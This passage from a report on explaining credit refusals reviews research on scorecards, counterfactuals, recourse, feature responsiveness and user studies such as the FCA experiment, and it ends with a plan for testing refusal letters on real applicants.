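| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ten groups, ranges | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| XGBoost, ranges | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression, ranges | 73.1% | 0.801 |
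| XGBoost, original features | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Logistic regression, original features | 69.9% | 0.771 |

The differences between the first three are too small to matter, so the grouping did not hurt performance on this dataset. But it did not make the individual features understandable. For one imaginary applicant, the model's four main factors included "AverageMInFile is 48 or less" and "AverageMInFile is 69 or less", which both use the same feature. One of the ten groups consists only of the external credit score, so citing it gives the applicant no explanation. The two approval rules of Hind, Wei and Zhang did not use that score and still reached 71%, although they were tested on the same data the algorithm had learned them from.

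On other datasets, simple models performed clearly worse than complex ones. Pratama and Tseng's logistic regression had an AUC of 0.866, compared with 0.940 for a random forest and 0.954 for their combination of five models. Geng and colleagues found that XGBoost separated defaulters from payers considerably better than logistic regression did.

Pratama and Tseng's data consist mostly of features applicants would recognise, such as income, age, time in a job and loan size. Their complex models were more accurate because of how they combined these features. So a lender can give up obscure features and still have a complex model whose decisions are hard to explain.

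Better simple models might close part of the gap. On HELOC, cutting the features into ranges raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.03. Neither of the 2026 studies tried this, so nobody knows how close a good scorecard would have come to the complex models on their data. A lender should build one and compare it with a complex model on its own applicants before choosing between them.

The comparison matters to applicants as well as lenders. Of the 5,095 people in Pratama and Tseng's test data who repaid, the logistic regression would have refused 570 and the random forest 44. If a good scorecard could not close most of that gap, using one to make letters clearer would mean refusing hundreds more people who would have repaid, most of whom would surely prefer a loan to a clearer letter.

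## Checking that the applicant can act on the reason

An applicant may be unable to act on a reason even if it is true and clearly worded. Nobody can erase a past default, and other facts can change in principle but not for a particular applicant. In *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) describe a hypothetical 22-year-old without a college degree whom a bank has refused. One method generates advice to reduce her credit card debt by 30% and triple her small savings. Another generates advice to pay off three of her five other loans and raise her monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000. Either set of changes would get her approved, but the second would require her to move from the 40th percentile of income to the 95th.

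People also differ in what they consider possible. For *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues interviewed 41 people twice about imaginary loan refusals. Each participant chose between two changes that would lead to approval, and the interviewer then made the preferred change larger until the participant no longer wanted it. One person could not realistically raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Another ruled out any credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments.

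In a pilot study with 20 other people, one participant ranked the credit score second among five possible changes, and another ranked it last. In the interviews, Choudhury and colleagues used each person's answers from the first session to estimate how hard they found each change. In the second session, people preferred the option that suited these estimates over the numerically smallest change about 80% of the time. The team recruited mostly through a university and personal contacts, so the 20% limit on income may not be typical. But a lender doesn't need a typical limit, because it can ask each applicant what she could manage.

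### From a counterfactual to an action

For the car buyer, a counterfactual explanation would be "if you had used 65% of your card limits, we would have approved the loan". She has recourse only if she can reach that level. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) point out in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a counterfactual describes the position a person needs to reach but not how to reach it, and they caution against treating it as a list of recommended actions.

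The usual formulas for the two ideas are similar. If x stands for the applicant's feature values and f for the model's decision, they are:

- counterfactual: find the values x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = approval
- recourse: among the changes a that she can make, find the one that costs her least and for which f(x + a) = approval

The second formula adds a list of possible changes and how hard each would be for the applicant, but these are still changes to features, and different actions can change the same feature. Suppose the car buyer owes $4,100 on cards with a combined limit of $5,000. She could lower her card use by repaying some of the debt. She could also lower it without reducing what she owes, by getting a higher limit, opening another card, or moving the balance to an instalment loan.

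These actions also affect other features. A new card with a $1,500 limit would reduce her card use to 63% and raise her score from 460 to 485, above the cut-off of 480. But applying for the card would add a fourth credit inquiry. If that lowered her score by 10 points, to 475, the lender would refuse her again. A lender should therefore include all of an action's effects when it calculates the new score.

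Applicants can sometimes change the loan they request more easily than their circumstances. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) contrasts telling a refused borrower that he would need $10,000 more income with offering to approve him if he extends his mortgage from 10 to 20 years. He could accept the longer term the same day, although he would pay more interest overall. Lenders should check such options first, but shouldn't assume that everyone prefers them. One participant in the pilot study by Choudhury and colleagues would rather have moved from a private employer to a government job than borrowed less.

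### Feature responsiveness scores

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon and colleagues propose a way to check whether changing a feature could help a particular applicant. The developer lists the values of the feature that she could reach and runs the model on each one:

responsiveness score = reachable values that lead to approval ÷ all reachable values

A score of 0 means that no change to this feature alone would be enough to change the decision, and a score of 1 means that every possible change would be. The list of possible changes has to be realistic. For example, applicants cannot change their age at will, and a person whose credit history grows by three years also gets three years older.

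Suppose the car buyer could reduce her card use to 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%. The table shows her score at each level and the decisions of two lenders that use the same scorecard with different cut-offs.

| Card use | Her score | Cut-off 480 | Cut-off 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 460 | Refused | Refused |
| 60% | 485 | Approved | Refused |
| 40% | 485 | Approved | Refused |
| 20% | 505 | Approved | Approved |
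| Responsiveness score | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At the stricter lender, one of the four levels leads to approval, so the responsiveness score is 0.25. The age of her oldest account scores 0 at both lenders because she cannot change it at will. The age will increase if she waits, but a lender would have to tell her that separately and give a date.

The score depends on which levels the developer lists, so a score of 0.25 does not mean that she has a 25% chance of getting the loan. If the list were 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the stricter lender's score would be 1. Cheon and colleagues justify counting all levels equally by pointing out that letters usually name a feature without stating how much it has to change. The more levels that work, the more likely an applicant is to reach one by guessing.

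If a lender tells the applicant to get her card use below 30%, she doesn't have to guess. At the stricter lender, she would have to repay more than $2,600 to do this. The most useful information in the score is therefore whether it is above zero. If it is, she needs to know the threshold.

### How often standard methods offer no route to approval

Cheon and colleagues tested the lists of reasons that lenders can produce with SHAP and LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one applicant. They trained three kinds of model on each of three public datasets, selected up to four features for every refused applicant, and checked whether changing any one of these features could lead to approval. The ranges in the table cover the three models.

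| Dataset | SHAP lists with no helpful feature | LIME lists with no helpful feature | Refused people whom one change could help | Refused people whom no change could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 77–82% | 87–93% | 25–41% | 22–53% |
| German Credit | 89–100% | 92–100% | 48–74% | 7–29% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27–47% | 42–66% | 72–93% | 0.2–16% |

The remaining people, between 7% and 37%, needed to change at least two features at once.

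The attribution methods are only partly responsible for the poor results in the first two columns. With logistic regression on HELOC, 59% of refused people had no single change that would help, so no list could have included one. SHAP included a helpful feature for a little over half of the other 41%, and LIME for fewer than a fifth. SHAP did worse with logistic regression on German Credit, where 74% of refused people had a helpful feature but the lists did not include it for any of them.

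The test is also strict in some ways. A letter that names card use and inquiries fails if neither change works alone, even though it may be exactly right for someone who has to improve both. In German Credit, the researchers treated the amount and length of the loan as fixed, so a person who could have got a smaller loan may count as having no way to be approved. But they allowed any other change that was not plainly impossible, including large increases in income, so real applicants would have fewer options than the test assumes.

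For logistic regression on HELOC, removing features that people cannot change, such as age, before ranking the rest reduced the share of SHAP lists with no helpful feature only from 77% to 70%. A feature that people can change may still not affect the score enough to matter.

Before choosing a model, lenders can also compare how many refused applicants could change the outcome. On the HELOC dataset, logistic regression and XGBoost were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.788 and 0.785, but no change could help 22% of the people refused by logistic regression and 53% of those refused by XGBoost. Some researchers include recourse in the model's training, for instance by requiring the effort needed for approval to be similar across groups. According to *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026), such methods that suit credit scoring and also examine risk and profit are still underdeveloped.

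#### How much to change, and in which direction

Even a helpful feature can mislead an applicant who doesn't know what to do with it. Cheon and colleagues repeated the analysis for XGBoost with exact values from the Give Me Some Credit dataset. One person was using 99% of their credit limits. The model would have approved them at 66%, refused them at 55%, and approved them again at 50%. Another earned $4,100 a month and could get the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of the lists included a feature that would reliably help once it moved past some threshold in the direction people expect.

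No lender should advise an applicant to earn less. If earning less is the only way an applicant could be approved, the lender has found a fault in its model. It can prevent such faults by requiring the predicted risk to only rise or only fall as each feature increases. Koklev found that this requirement reduces accuracy only slightly.

#### Reasons and advice need separate lists

Cheon and colleagues suggest that lenders use responsiveness scores instead of SHAP and LIME to choose the reasons, and withhold explanations from people whom no change could help. An American lender could not lawfully withhold them, since it must state the principal reasons whether or not the applicant can act on them. The feature that would help the applicant most if changed may also not be a principal reason. Suppose a lender refuses a man mainly because of a past default, but he could make up the missing points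 by paying down his credit cards. A letter that mentioned only his cards would leave out the default, and if the record of it was wrong, he would not know to dispute it.

The letter should therefore list the reasons for the refusal, and then list separately what could lead to approval. If nothing could lead to approval, the lender should say so and give the date the default will leave the record, so that the applicant doesn't waste money on changes that cannot work.

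### Whether to tell people what to do

Lenders also have to decide how specific their advice should be. In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, Singh and colleagues compared three ways of giving advice. They wrote 15 scenarios based on Lending Club data and asked 54 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rank three explanations of about equal length for each scenario, which produced 810 rankings. The last column, calculated from the published counts, excludes the six scenarios in which the lender approved the loan.

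| Type of explanation | Example for an applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is 52% | First choice, all scenarios | First choice, nine refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare counterfactual | With a ratio below 33%, you would have got the loan | 25% | 20% |
| General direction | The ratio must be 33%, so reduce your total debt | 26% | 25% |
| Specific action | The ratio must be 33%, so pay off your car loan | 49% | 55% |

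People who chose the specific action often wrote that it told the customer what to do next. One thought the bare counterfactual was honest but would leave the customer wondering. Those who chose the general direction liked that it left the customer free to choose. Those who chose the bare counterfactual often liked that it stated the facts or the exact limit.

The preference for specific advice nearly disappeared when the advice was about income. Evan earned $30,000 and needed more than $42,000, and the specific advice was to seek a promotion, a second job or a new job. Twenty people ranked it first, 19 preferred the bare counterfactual, and 15 chose the general direction. Several called the advice condescending or impolite, and one pointed out that Evan might not be able to earn more. By contrast, 38 of the 54 chose the specific advice to pay off a car loan. Singh and colleagues took their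 suggestions from financial advice websites, so people may resent advice in a refusal letter that they would accept if they had looked it up themselves.

The participants played loan officers choosing what to tell a customer, so the results show what people would be willing to say to someone else. Applicants might react differently. The study also measured only preferences, not whether the advice would work. One explanation for Judith was that automatic card payments could raise her credit rating from F, the worst possible, to C in six months. A lender should make such a promise only if its own records show that people in her position usually achieve this.

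A sensible letter would always include the threshold, and would add a specific action when the lender has checked that the action works. When the reason is income, the threshold alone is probably enough.

### When a true reason leads to wrong advice

An applicant can be given a true reason for a refusal, fix the problem, and still be refused again. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family that applies for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in, and either fact disqualifies it. A language model cited only the assets when explaining the refusal. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, the housing authority would still refuse it because of the home.

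Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules. Four cover access to computer systems, and three cover eligibility for food assistance, public housing or student aid in the United States. Each explanation passed if some change to the facts it named would reverse the decision without changing what the person had asked for.

In six of the seven systems, naming one correct reason almost never passed the check when several independent reasons applied. The seventh was an exception because its reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact removed all of them.

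In cases with more than one reason, the explanations from the five most capable models passed 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest models. With four or more independent reasons, the average for the five best fell to 84%. For these figures, the models were asked to write two to four sentences for an internal log, which encourages them to leave things out. Most of the small models did better when they wrote to the person concerned at whatever length they needed.

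Asking for every rule that caused the refusal helped more, raising the pass rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 models with the most room to improve. Asking what the applicant should change did not help the three small models tested. When asked this, only about a fifth of their explanations contained advice that worked exactly as written.

Checking whether the stated reasons were true did not reveal the problem. Three language models acting as judges rated at least 84% of the explanations highly for correctness, but these ratings were a poor guide to which explanations would help. When asked whether following the explanation would work, the best judge separated good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97. A lender that owns the decision rules can test an explanation without a judge by making the proposed changes to the application and running it again.

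None of the seven systems concerns credit, so applying the results to lenders is an inference. The inference is most convincing for lenders with several separate requirements. Suppose the car lender also refused anyone who had been in a job for less than a year, and the car buyer had started hers a month ago. She might pay down her cards, reapply after three months and be refused because of her job. The first letter could still have been lawful, because the American rules require reasons from the step she failed, and a system that stops at the first failure may never have checked how long she had been in her job. The lender should run the remaining checks before giving advice.

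The inference is weaker for a scorecard, where a gain on one feature can make up for a loss on another. The car buyer, for example, has two principal reasons against her but has to fix only one. For more complex credit models, the HELOC results are better evidence because they show directly that many people would have to change two or more features together.

### When the applicant returns

Acting on advice can take months, and applicants may complete only part of it, as *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out for people seeking mortgages. At the stricter lender, the car buyer could repay $2,350, reduce her card use to 35%, and still be 15 points short. Repaying another few hundred dollars would get her the loan. If the letter told her only to use less of her card limits, she might reasonably conclude the advice was wrong and give up.

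The model may also have changed by then. When SCHUFA replaced its score in March 2026, a person who had spent the winter improving her old score could have gained less than she expected. A lender could reduce this risk by promising to honour a stated threshold for, say, six months, as long as nothing else in the application gets worse. The lender would have to approve some loans that it would refuse under its new model, but without such a promise the applicant bears all the risk of the change.

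Advice from one lender can hurt an applicant at another. In a scenario by Singh and colleagues, Loren has to reduce the combined limit on her credit cards from $25,000 to less than $10,000. If she owed $4,000 and lowered her limits without paying any of it off, she would be using more than 40% of her combined limit instead of 16%, and would lose 20 points on the car lender's scorecard. Lenders should make clear in the letter that their advice applies only to them.

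Finally, following the advice may improve the score without making the applicant any more able to repay. If the car buyer's card company raised her limit by $1,500 without a new inquiry, she would pass the car lender's cut-off while owing as much as before. The model learned that people with low card use default less often, but many of them probably had low debts or careful habits, and raising her limit doesn't reduce her debts or change her habits.

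According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), the studies it covered assumed that applicants act truthfully and do not game the model. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, warn that explanations can show some users which features to manipulate.

Lenders could use this to justify vague reasons, but vague reasons would also withhold useful advice from people who would repay their debts. Lenders would do better to recommend actions that directly make repayment easier, such as paying off a loan, and to rely less on features that people can improve without becoming safer borrowers. A lender can test its advice by comparing default rates between borrowers who followed it before getting a loan and other borrowers with the same score. If those who followed the advice default more often, it raised their scores by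 more than it reduced their risk.

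## Testing explanations on applicants

A lender can check without involving applicants whether a reason drove the score and whether following its advice would lead to approval. It has to ask applicants, or observe what they do, to find out whether they understand the reason, consider it fair and know what to do next. Researchers have tested explanations on thousands of people but measured different things, and a letter that does well on one measure may do badly on another.

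### Five things to measure

| Measure | A test for the car buyer | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Ask whether repaying $1,000 of her card debt would help | She may understand the reason and think it unfair |
| Perceived fairness | Ask whether a lender may fairly consider her card use | She may approve of a reason that played no part in the refusal |
| Satisfaction | Ask whether the letter told her enough | She may be happy with a letter she misread |
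| Spotting errors | Show her a letter with a wrong card balance and see whether she objects | She may catch the error but not know how to get the loan |
| Choosing a next step | Ask what she will do, and run the model on her answer | She may pick the right step without knowing why it works |

*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl, 2021) found some evidence that ratings of understandability, fairness and trust measure different things. In this pilot study, 58 people rated explanations of refused home loans. The correlation between how understandable they found the explanation and how fair they found the procedure was only 0.23, which could have been chance in such a small sample. Perceived fairness of the procedure and trust had a correlation of 0.78.

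Measured comprehension also depends on whether people rate their own understanding or are tested on it. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users’ Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 people whether explanations were understandable. Someone who wrongly thinks that "high card use" means shopping often with a card would answer yes, but a question with a right answer would reveal the mistake.

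### The FCA experiment

The best test so far of whether people can judge a credit decision comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults through the survey site Prolific. Participants imagined they had applied for a credit card. They saw a financial profile, which they were to treat as true, and a message from the lender explaining its decision. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for each correct answer. The team warned them that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes.

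Each participant saw one of four types of explanation, chosen at random:

- **Data list:** all six facts available to the algorithm, with their sources and the averages for past applicants, but not which facts counted
- **Feature list:** only the facts that counted, with their importance and whether they helped or hurt
- **Combined:** the feature list with sources and averages
- **Combined plus rule:** the same, with the exact rule that the algorithm applied

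The algorithm was a simple decision tree that the team had built from real credit files to predict missed payments. Everyone judged the same five decisions. One approval and one refusal were correct, and the other three refusals each contained an error:

- **Wrong data:** the lender counted a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- **Too much weight on one feature:** the algorithm rejected someone who earned £180,000 and used 11% of their credit limit, solely because of one debt collection account.
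- **Ignored income:** the algorithm rejected someone who earned £280,000 because of a late payment, high card use and little credit paid off.

The table gives the results for the data list and the differences from it in percentage points.

| Result | Data list | Feature list | Combined | Combined plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
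| Challenged too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Thought they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

All the nonzero differences were statistically significant. For the two correct decisions, more than 90% of people in every group judged correctly, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

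People who learned how the algorithm worked were therefore more satisfied and more confident, but worse at judging its decisions. The overall effect was modest. Only the explanation with the rule had an effect larger than five percentage points, which the team had set beforehand as a meaningful difference. The effects on the two errors of logic were much larger.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the algorithm's logic checked whether the lender had followed it, not whether it made sense. Another possible reason is that only the data list showed the applicant's income next to the average. Everyone could find the £280,000 income in the profile, but it is harder to overlook beside an average of £43,166. This can't explain the effect of the rule, because the two combined explanations listed the same facts. Adding only the rule reduced the share who challenged the overreliance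 on one feature from 71% to 59%.

If a model ignores income, a faithful explanation that lists the features affecting the decision will not mention income, and applicants may not notice that something they consider important is missing. A lender could add "we did not consider your income", but the FCA did not test such a sentence.

#### Finding the error as well as the wrong decision

The lender wrote that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so noticing that a decision was wrong would not have been enough. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reports what share of those who challenged each wrong decision also chose the right reason from a list. Multiplying this by the share of participants who challenged the decision gives the proportion of all participants who did both.

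| Error | Data list | Feature list |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | 64% | 76% |
| Ignored income | 31% | 16% |

So the feature list worked considerably better when the data was wrong, although it had raised the share of challenges by only two points. When the problem was overreliance on one feature, at most 19% of challengers in any group chose the intended answer. About 79% chose "not considering a piece of information that is important", which is nearly the same complaint.

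The best explanation depends on which errors applicants face. The FCA's overall score gives equal weight to all five decisions, two of which contain errors of logic. If wrong data were much more common in practice, the feature list might be the best explanation.

The definition of an error of logic is also debatable. The team labelled those two refusals wrong because they differed from its own predictions of who would miss a payment. A real person with a high income and a recent debt collection account might still be a bad risk.

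#### What people understood

On the comprehension questions, the feature list raised the share who could identify the most important feature from 67% to about 85%, which is unsurprising since the data list did not rank the features. But only 46% of the data list group and 34% of those who saw the rule knew that the algorithm just flagged risky applications for staff to review. The rule ended with "then Reject the application", which gave those who saw it some reason to think the algorithm made the decision.

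The two FCA documents give different versions of another question. The main report describes it as a question about how debt collection accounts affected approval, but the one printed in the annex is about income. If participants saw the annex version, they could have answered from common sense, and the 86% who got it right may have learned nothing from the explanation.

### Which format people prefer

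*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) measured preferences with conjoint analysis, a marketing method in which people choose between products that differ in several ways at once and a statistical model estimates how much each difference matters. In this study, people chose between two explanations, one a counterfactual and the other a ranking of the features behind the decision. The explanations also contained either three or six features, described either specifically or in broad terms.

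In the first study, 216 Americans judged explanations of online advertisements and loan refusals. For advertisements, they preferred rankings of the features that had led to the decision. For loan refusals, they did not significantly prefer any format over another. In the second study, 960 people judged explanations of approved or refused loans for a laptop or a home.

The table shows the chance, calculated from the second study's estimates, that a person with average preferences would choose an explanation with a given feature over one that was otherwise the same. The ranking includes features that made people more or less likely to choose an explanation.

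| Decision | Ranking over counterfactual | Specific over broad features | Six over three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop loan approved | 86% | 73% | 68% |
| Mortgage approved | 83% | 72% | 67% |
| Laptop loan refused | 57% | 73% | 52% |
| Mortgage refused | 49% | 79% | 64% |

Counterfactuals were unpopular after an approval, when they described how people could have lost the loan. After a refusal, they were about as popular as rankings. The 57%, 49% and 52% are not significantly different from an even split. For refusals, specific features mattered more than the format, which supports using the narrowest phrase that applicants understand.

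Participants chose on behalf of an invented consumer, and the researchers did not test whether the preferred explanations helped anyone understand or challenge a decision. Showing two explanations together may also exaggerate the importance of format. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, reports three experiments on loans and other automated decisions. The style of explanation affected how just people thought the decisions were mainly when they saw several styles. A refused applicant normally gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. Each FCA participant also saw only one type of explanation, yet judgements differed considerably between types, so a format can affect what people do even if they would not notice it.

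### How much to tell people

Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, varied the amount of information instead. They analysed answers from 397 people, each of whom read about two refused home loan applications. One group learned only that the company had refused the loan. The others also learned that the decision was automated, and each successive group received all the previous group's information plus something more. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how adequate the information about the decision was and how trustworthy the system was.

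| Information | Adequacy of information | Trustworthiness | Asked for nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 21% |
| Plus the factors and the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 54% |
| Plus the order of importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 63% |
| Plus three counterfactuals | 3.68 | 3.51 | 78% |

The adequacy rating rose by about 0.9 standard deviations from the least to the most information, a large effect, and trust rose by about half a standard deviation. The last column is less reliable because the researchers counted people who left the question blank as having enough information.

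Schoeffer and colleagues call the first rating informational fairness. It measures whether people feel well enough informed to judge the system, not whether they consider its decisions fair. The 2021 pilot also asked participants to rate the fairness of the procedure. The average for this rating rose from 3.28 with the factors alone to 3.91 with all the information, but the difference was no longer clearly significant after the researchers accounted for participants' gender.

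Higher trust is desirable only if the system is trustworthy. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that more information about a bad system should lower trust, but their participants all judged the same model, so the study did not test this. The FCA experiment suggests that it may not, since people challenged faulty logic less often after they had seen it.

Liedeker and colleagues also found that about 35% of people considered an explanation with one feature detailed enough, compared with 50% for two features and 60% for three. But explanations with two features were the most understandable, slightly ahead of those with three. A lender should therefore not use satisfaction alone to decide how many reasons to give.

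### Testing the format but not the reason

A semi-factual explanation describes what could have been different without changing the decision, for instance "even if you had asked for less, we would still have refused". This could save a refused applicant from a pointless second application, but it doesn't identify what would help her.

*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* therefore proposes adding a reason. In its first user study, 15 people read 32 invented loan decisions and chose the more useful of two explanations for each. They chose the version with a reason 69% of the time for approvals and 80% for refusals. Another 15 people compared explanations without reasons and mostly chose the ones the algorithm rated as better, at similar rates. These preferences are clear, but with so few people the exact percentages could easily change.

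In one of the sample refusals, Cora, aged 57, had asked for $14,318. Participants could either tell her only that the bank would have refused even $1,397, or add "because your Age is 57". They could not say that age was an unfair reason, or replace it with another. In the study by Luo and colleagues, age was among the features that people most often wanted to check for discrimination. The 80% result shows that people want some reason for a refusal, but not that they accept the reasons the algorithm supplied.

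Age may not have been the main reason. The algorithm gradually changes the loan amount and selects the feature whose contribution to the prediction rises most steadily. A feature with a small but steadily rising contribution can therefore be chosen over one that contributes much more.

This weakness is common. Researchers take the features of a public dataset and compare ways of presenting them, so every format contains the same kind of reason. The table shows which of the main studies have this weakness.

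| Study | Source of the features | Could people react to different content? |
|---|---|---|
| *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* | Five features from German Credit | No |
| Liedeker and colleagues | German Credit | Only to a different number of features |
| Schoeffer and colleagues, both studies | A public home loan dataset from Kaggle | They could call features inappropriate, but all saw the same ones |
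| Ramon and colleagues | Written by the researchers | Yes, to specific or broad descriptions |
| Belton and colleagues | Credit files held by the FCA | Partly, since some explanations left out unused features |

The criticism therefore best fits the studies in the first three rows. It also applies to the study of directive explanations, whose scenarios came from Lending Club data. The other two studies did not use public benchmarks, but their researchers still chose the features.

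Participants' comments in the 2022 study suggest that how people react to an explanation format can depend on its content. Many participants objected to the use of gender, education or marital status. In 72% of the comments about inappropriate factors, participants called the factors irrelevant to repayment, and in 28% they called them morally wrong. In about 20% of the comments on the counterfactuals, participants doubted that the proposed changes would help, especially a different property area or a higher income for the co-applicant. The same format might have seemed more sensible with a different dataset.

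Researchers could test this by varying both content and format. Half the participants could read that a lender refused someone for high card use and a short credit history, and the other half could read that the reasons were low income and few savings. Within each half, some would see a ranking and others a counterfactual. If the same format did better in both halves, the choice of dataset would matter less than it seems to.

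### What imagined refusals cannot show

Participants in these studies had no loan at stake. The FCA paid its participants for correct judgements, so they had a reason to accept a correct refusal, and about 94% did. A real applicant wants the money and may challenge a refusal even if she suspects it is right.

Errors were also easier to find in the experiment than in practice. Participants had the correct profile in front of them and could compare it with the lender's message. A real applicant may have to remember whether she paid a bill late 20 months ago, or order her credit report to check. Lenders should therefore probably expect a smaller share of applicants to notice wrong data than the 92% who did in the experiment.

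Finally, participants could not act on what they had learned. They could choose a sensible step for an invented borrower, but researchers could not observe whether they would repay a card for six months. Researchers can still use imagined refusals to include deliberate errors, which a lender can't do in real letters, and to discard confusing wording with little effort.

### A test plan for a lender

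A lender that wants to replace its refusal letter could test the new one on real applicants as follows.

Before sending either letter, the lender confirms that the stated features drove the score and runs the model to check that following any advice would have the stated effect. This ensures that no applicant receives a false reason for the sake of the test.

**2. The lender assigns the letters at random.** Half of the refused applicants get the current letter and half get the new one. If the new letter changes both the wording of the reasons and the advice, the lender should use four versions to separate the two effects. Anyone who applies again during the test gets the same version.

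**3. Ask about each of the four demands separately.** A few days later, the lender offers payment for a short survey. It first asks applicants to explain in their own words why it refused them, before any list can suggest an answer. The questions for the car buyer might then be:

| Demand | Question | How to judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | If you repaid $1,000 of your card debt, would your chance of approval rise, fall or stay the same? | Compare it with the model |
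| Fair | Is it fair for a lender to consider how much of your card limits you use? | Use her rating, and ask separately about the decision |
| Usable | What, if anything, will you do before you apply again? | Run the model with that change |
| True | Is the information about you in the letter correct? | Check disputed facts with the credit bureau |

The last question is meant only to reveal wrong data, since the lender has already checked in step 1 that the information drove the decision. The lender should also ask the applicant whether she had enough information, but only to measure her satisfaction.

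**4. The lender follows everyone for a year.** It records who disputed an error, who improved the feature named in the letter, who applied again, who got a loan, and whether borrowers repay. It should compare everyone who was sent each letter, not just those who answered the survey, because people who answer may be more organised or more determined to borrow. With applicants' permission, credit bureau data could also show loans from other lenders.

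**5. The lender chooses the main result and the sample size in advance.** If the main result is the share of applicants who name a step that would work, and the lender hopes to raise it from 30% to 40%, the lender needs about 350 answers for each version of the letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If one in ten people answers, the lender must send about 3,500 letters of each version. That many letters would also be enough to detect an increase from 5% to 7% in the share who get a loan within a year, which requires about 2,200 people per version and no survey answers.

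The lender should also decide beforehand what to do if the results conflict. If applicants prefer the new letter but choose fewer effective steps after reading it, the lender should revise the letter and test it again.
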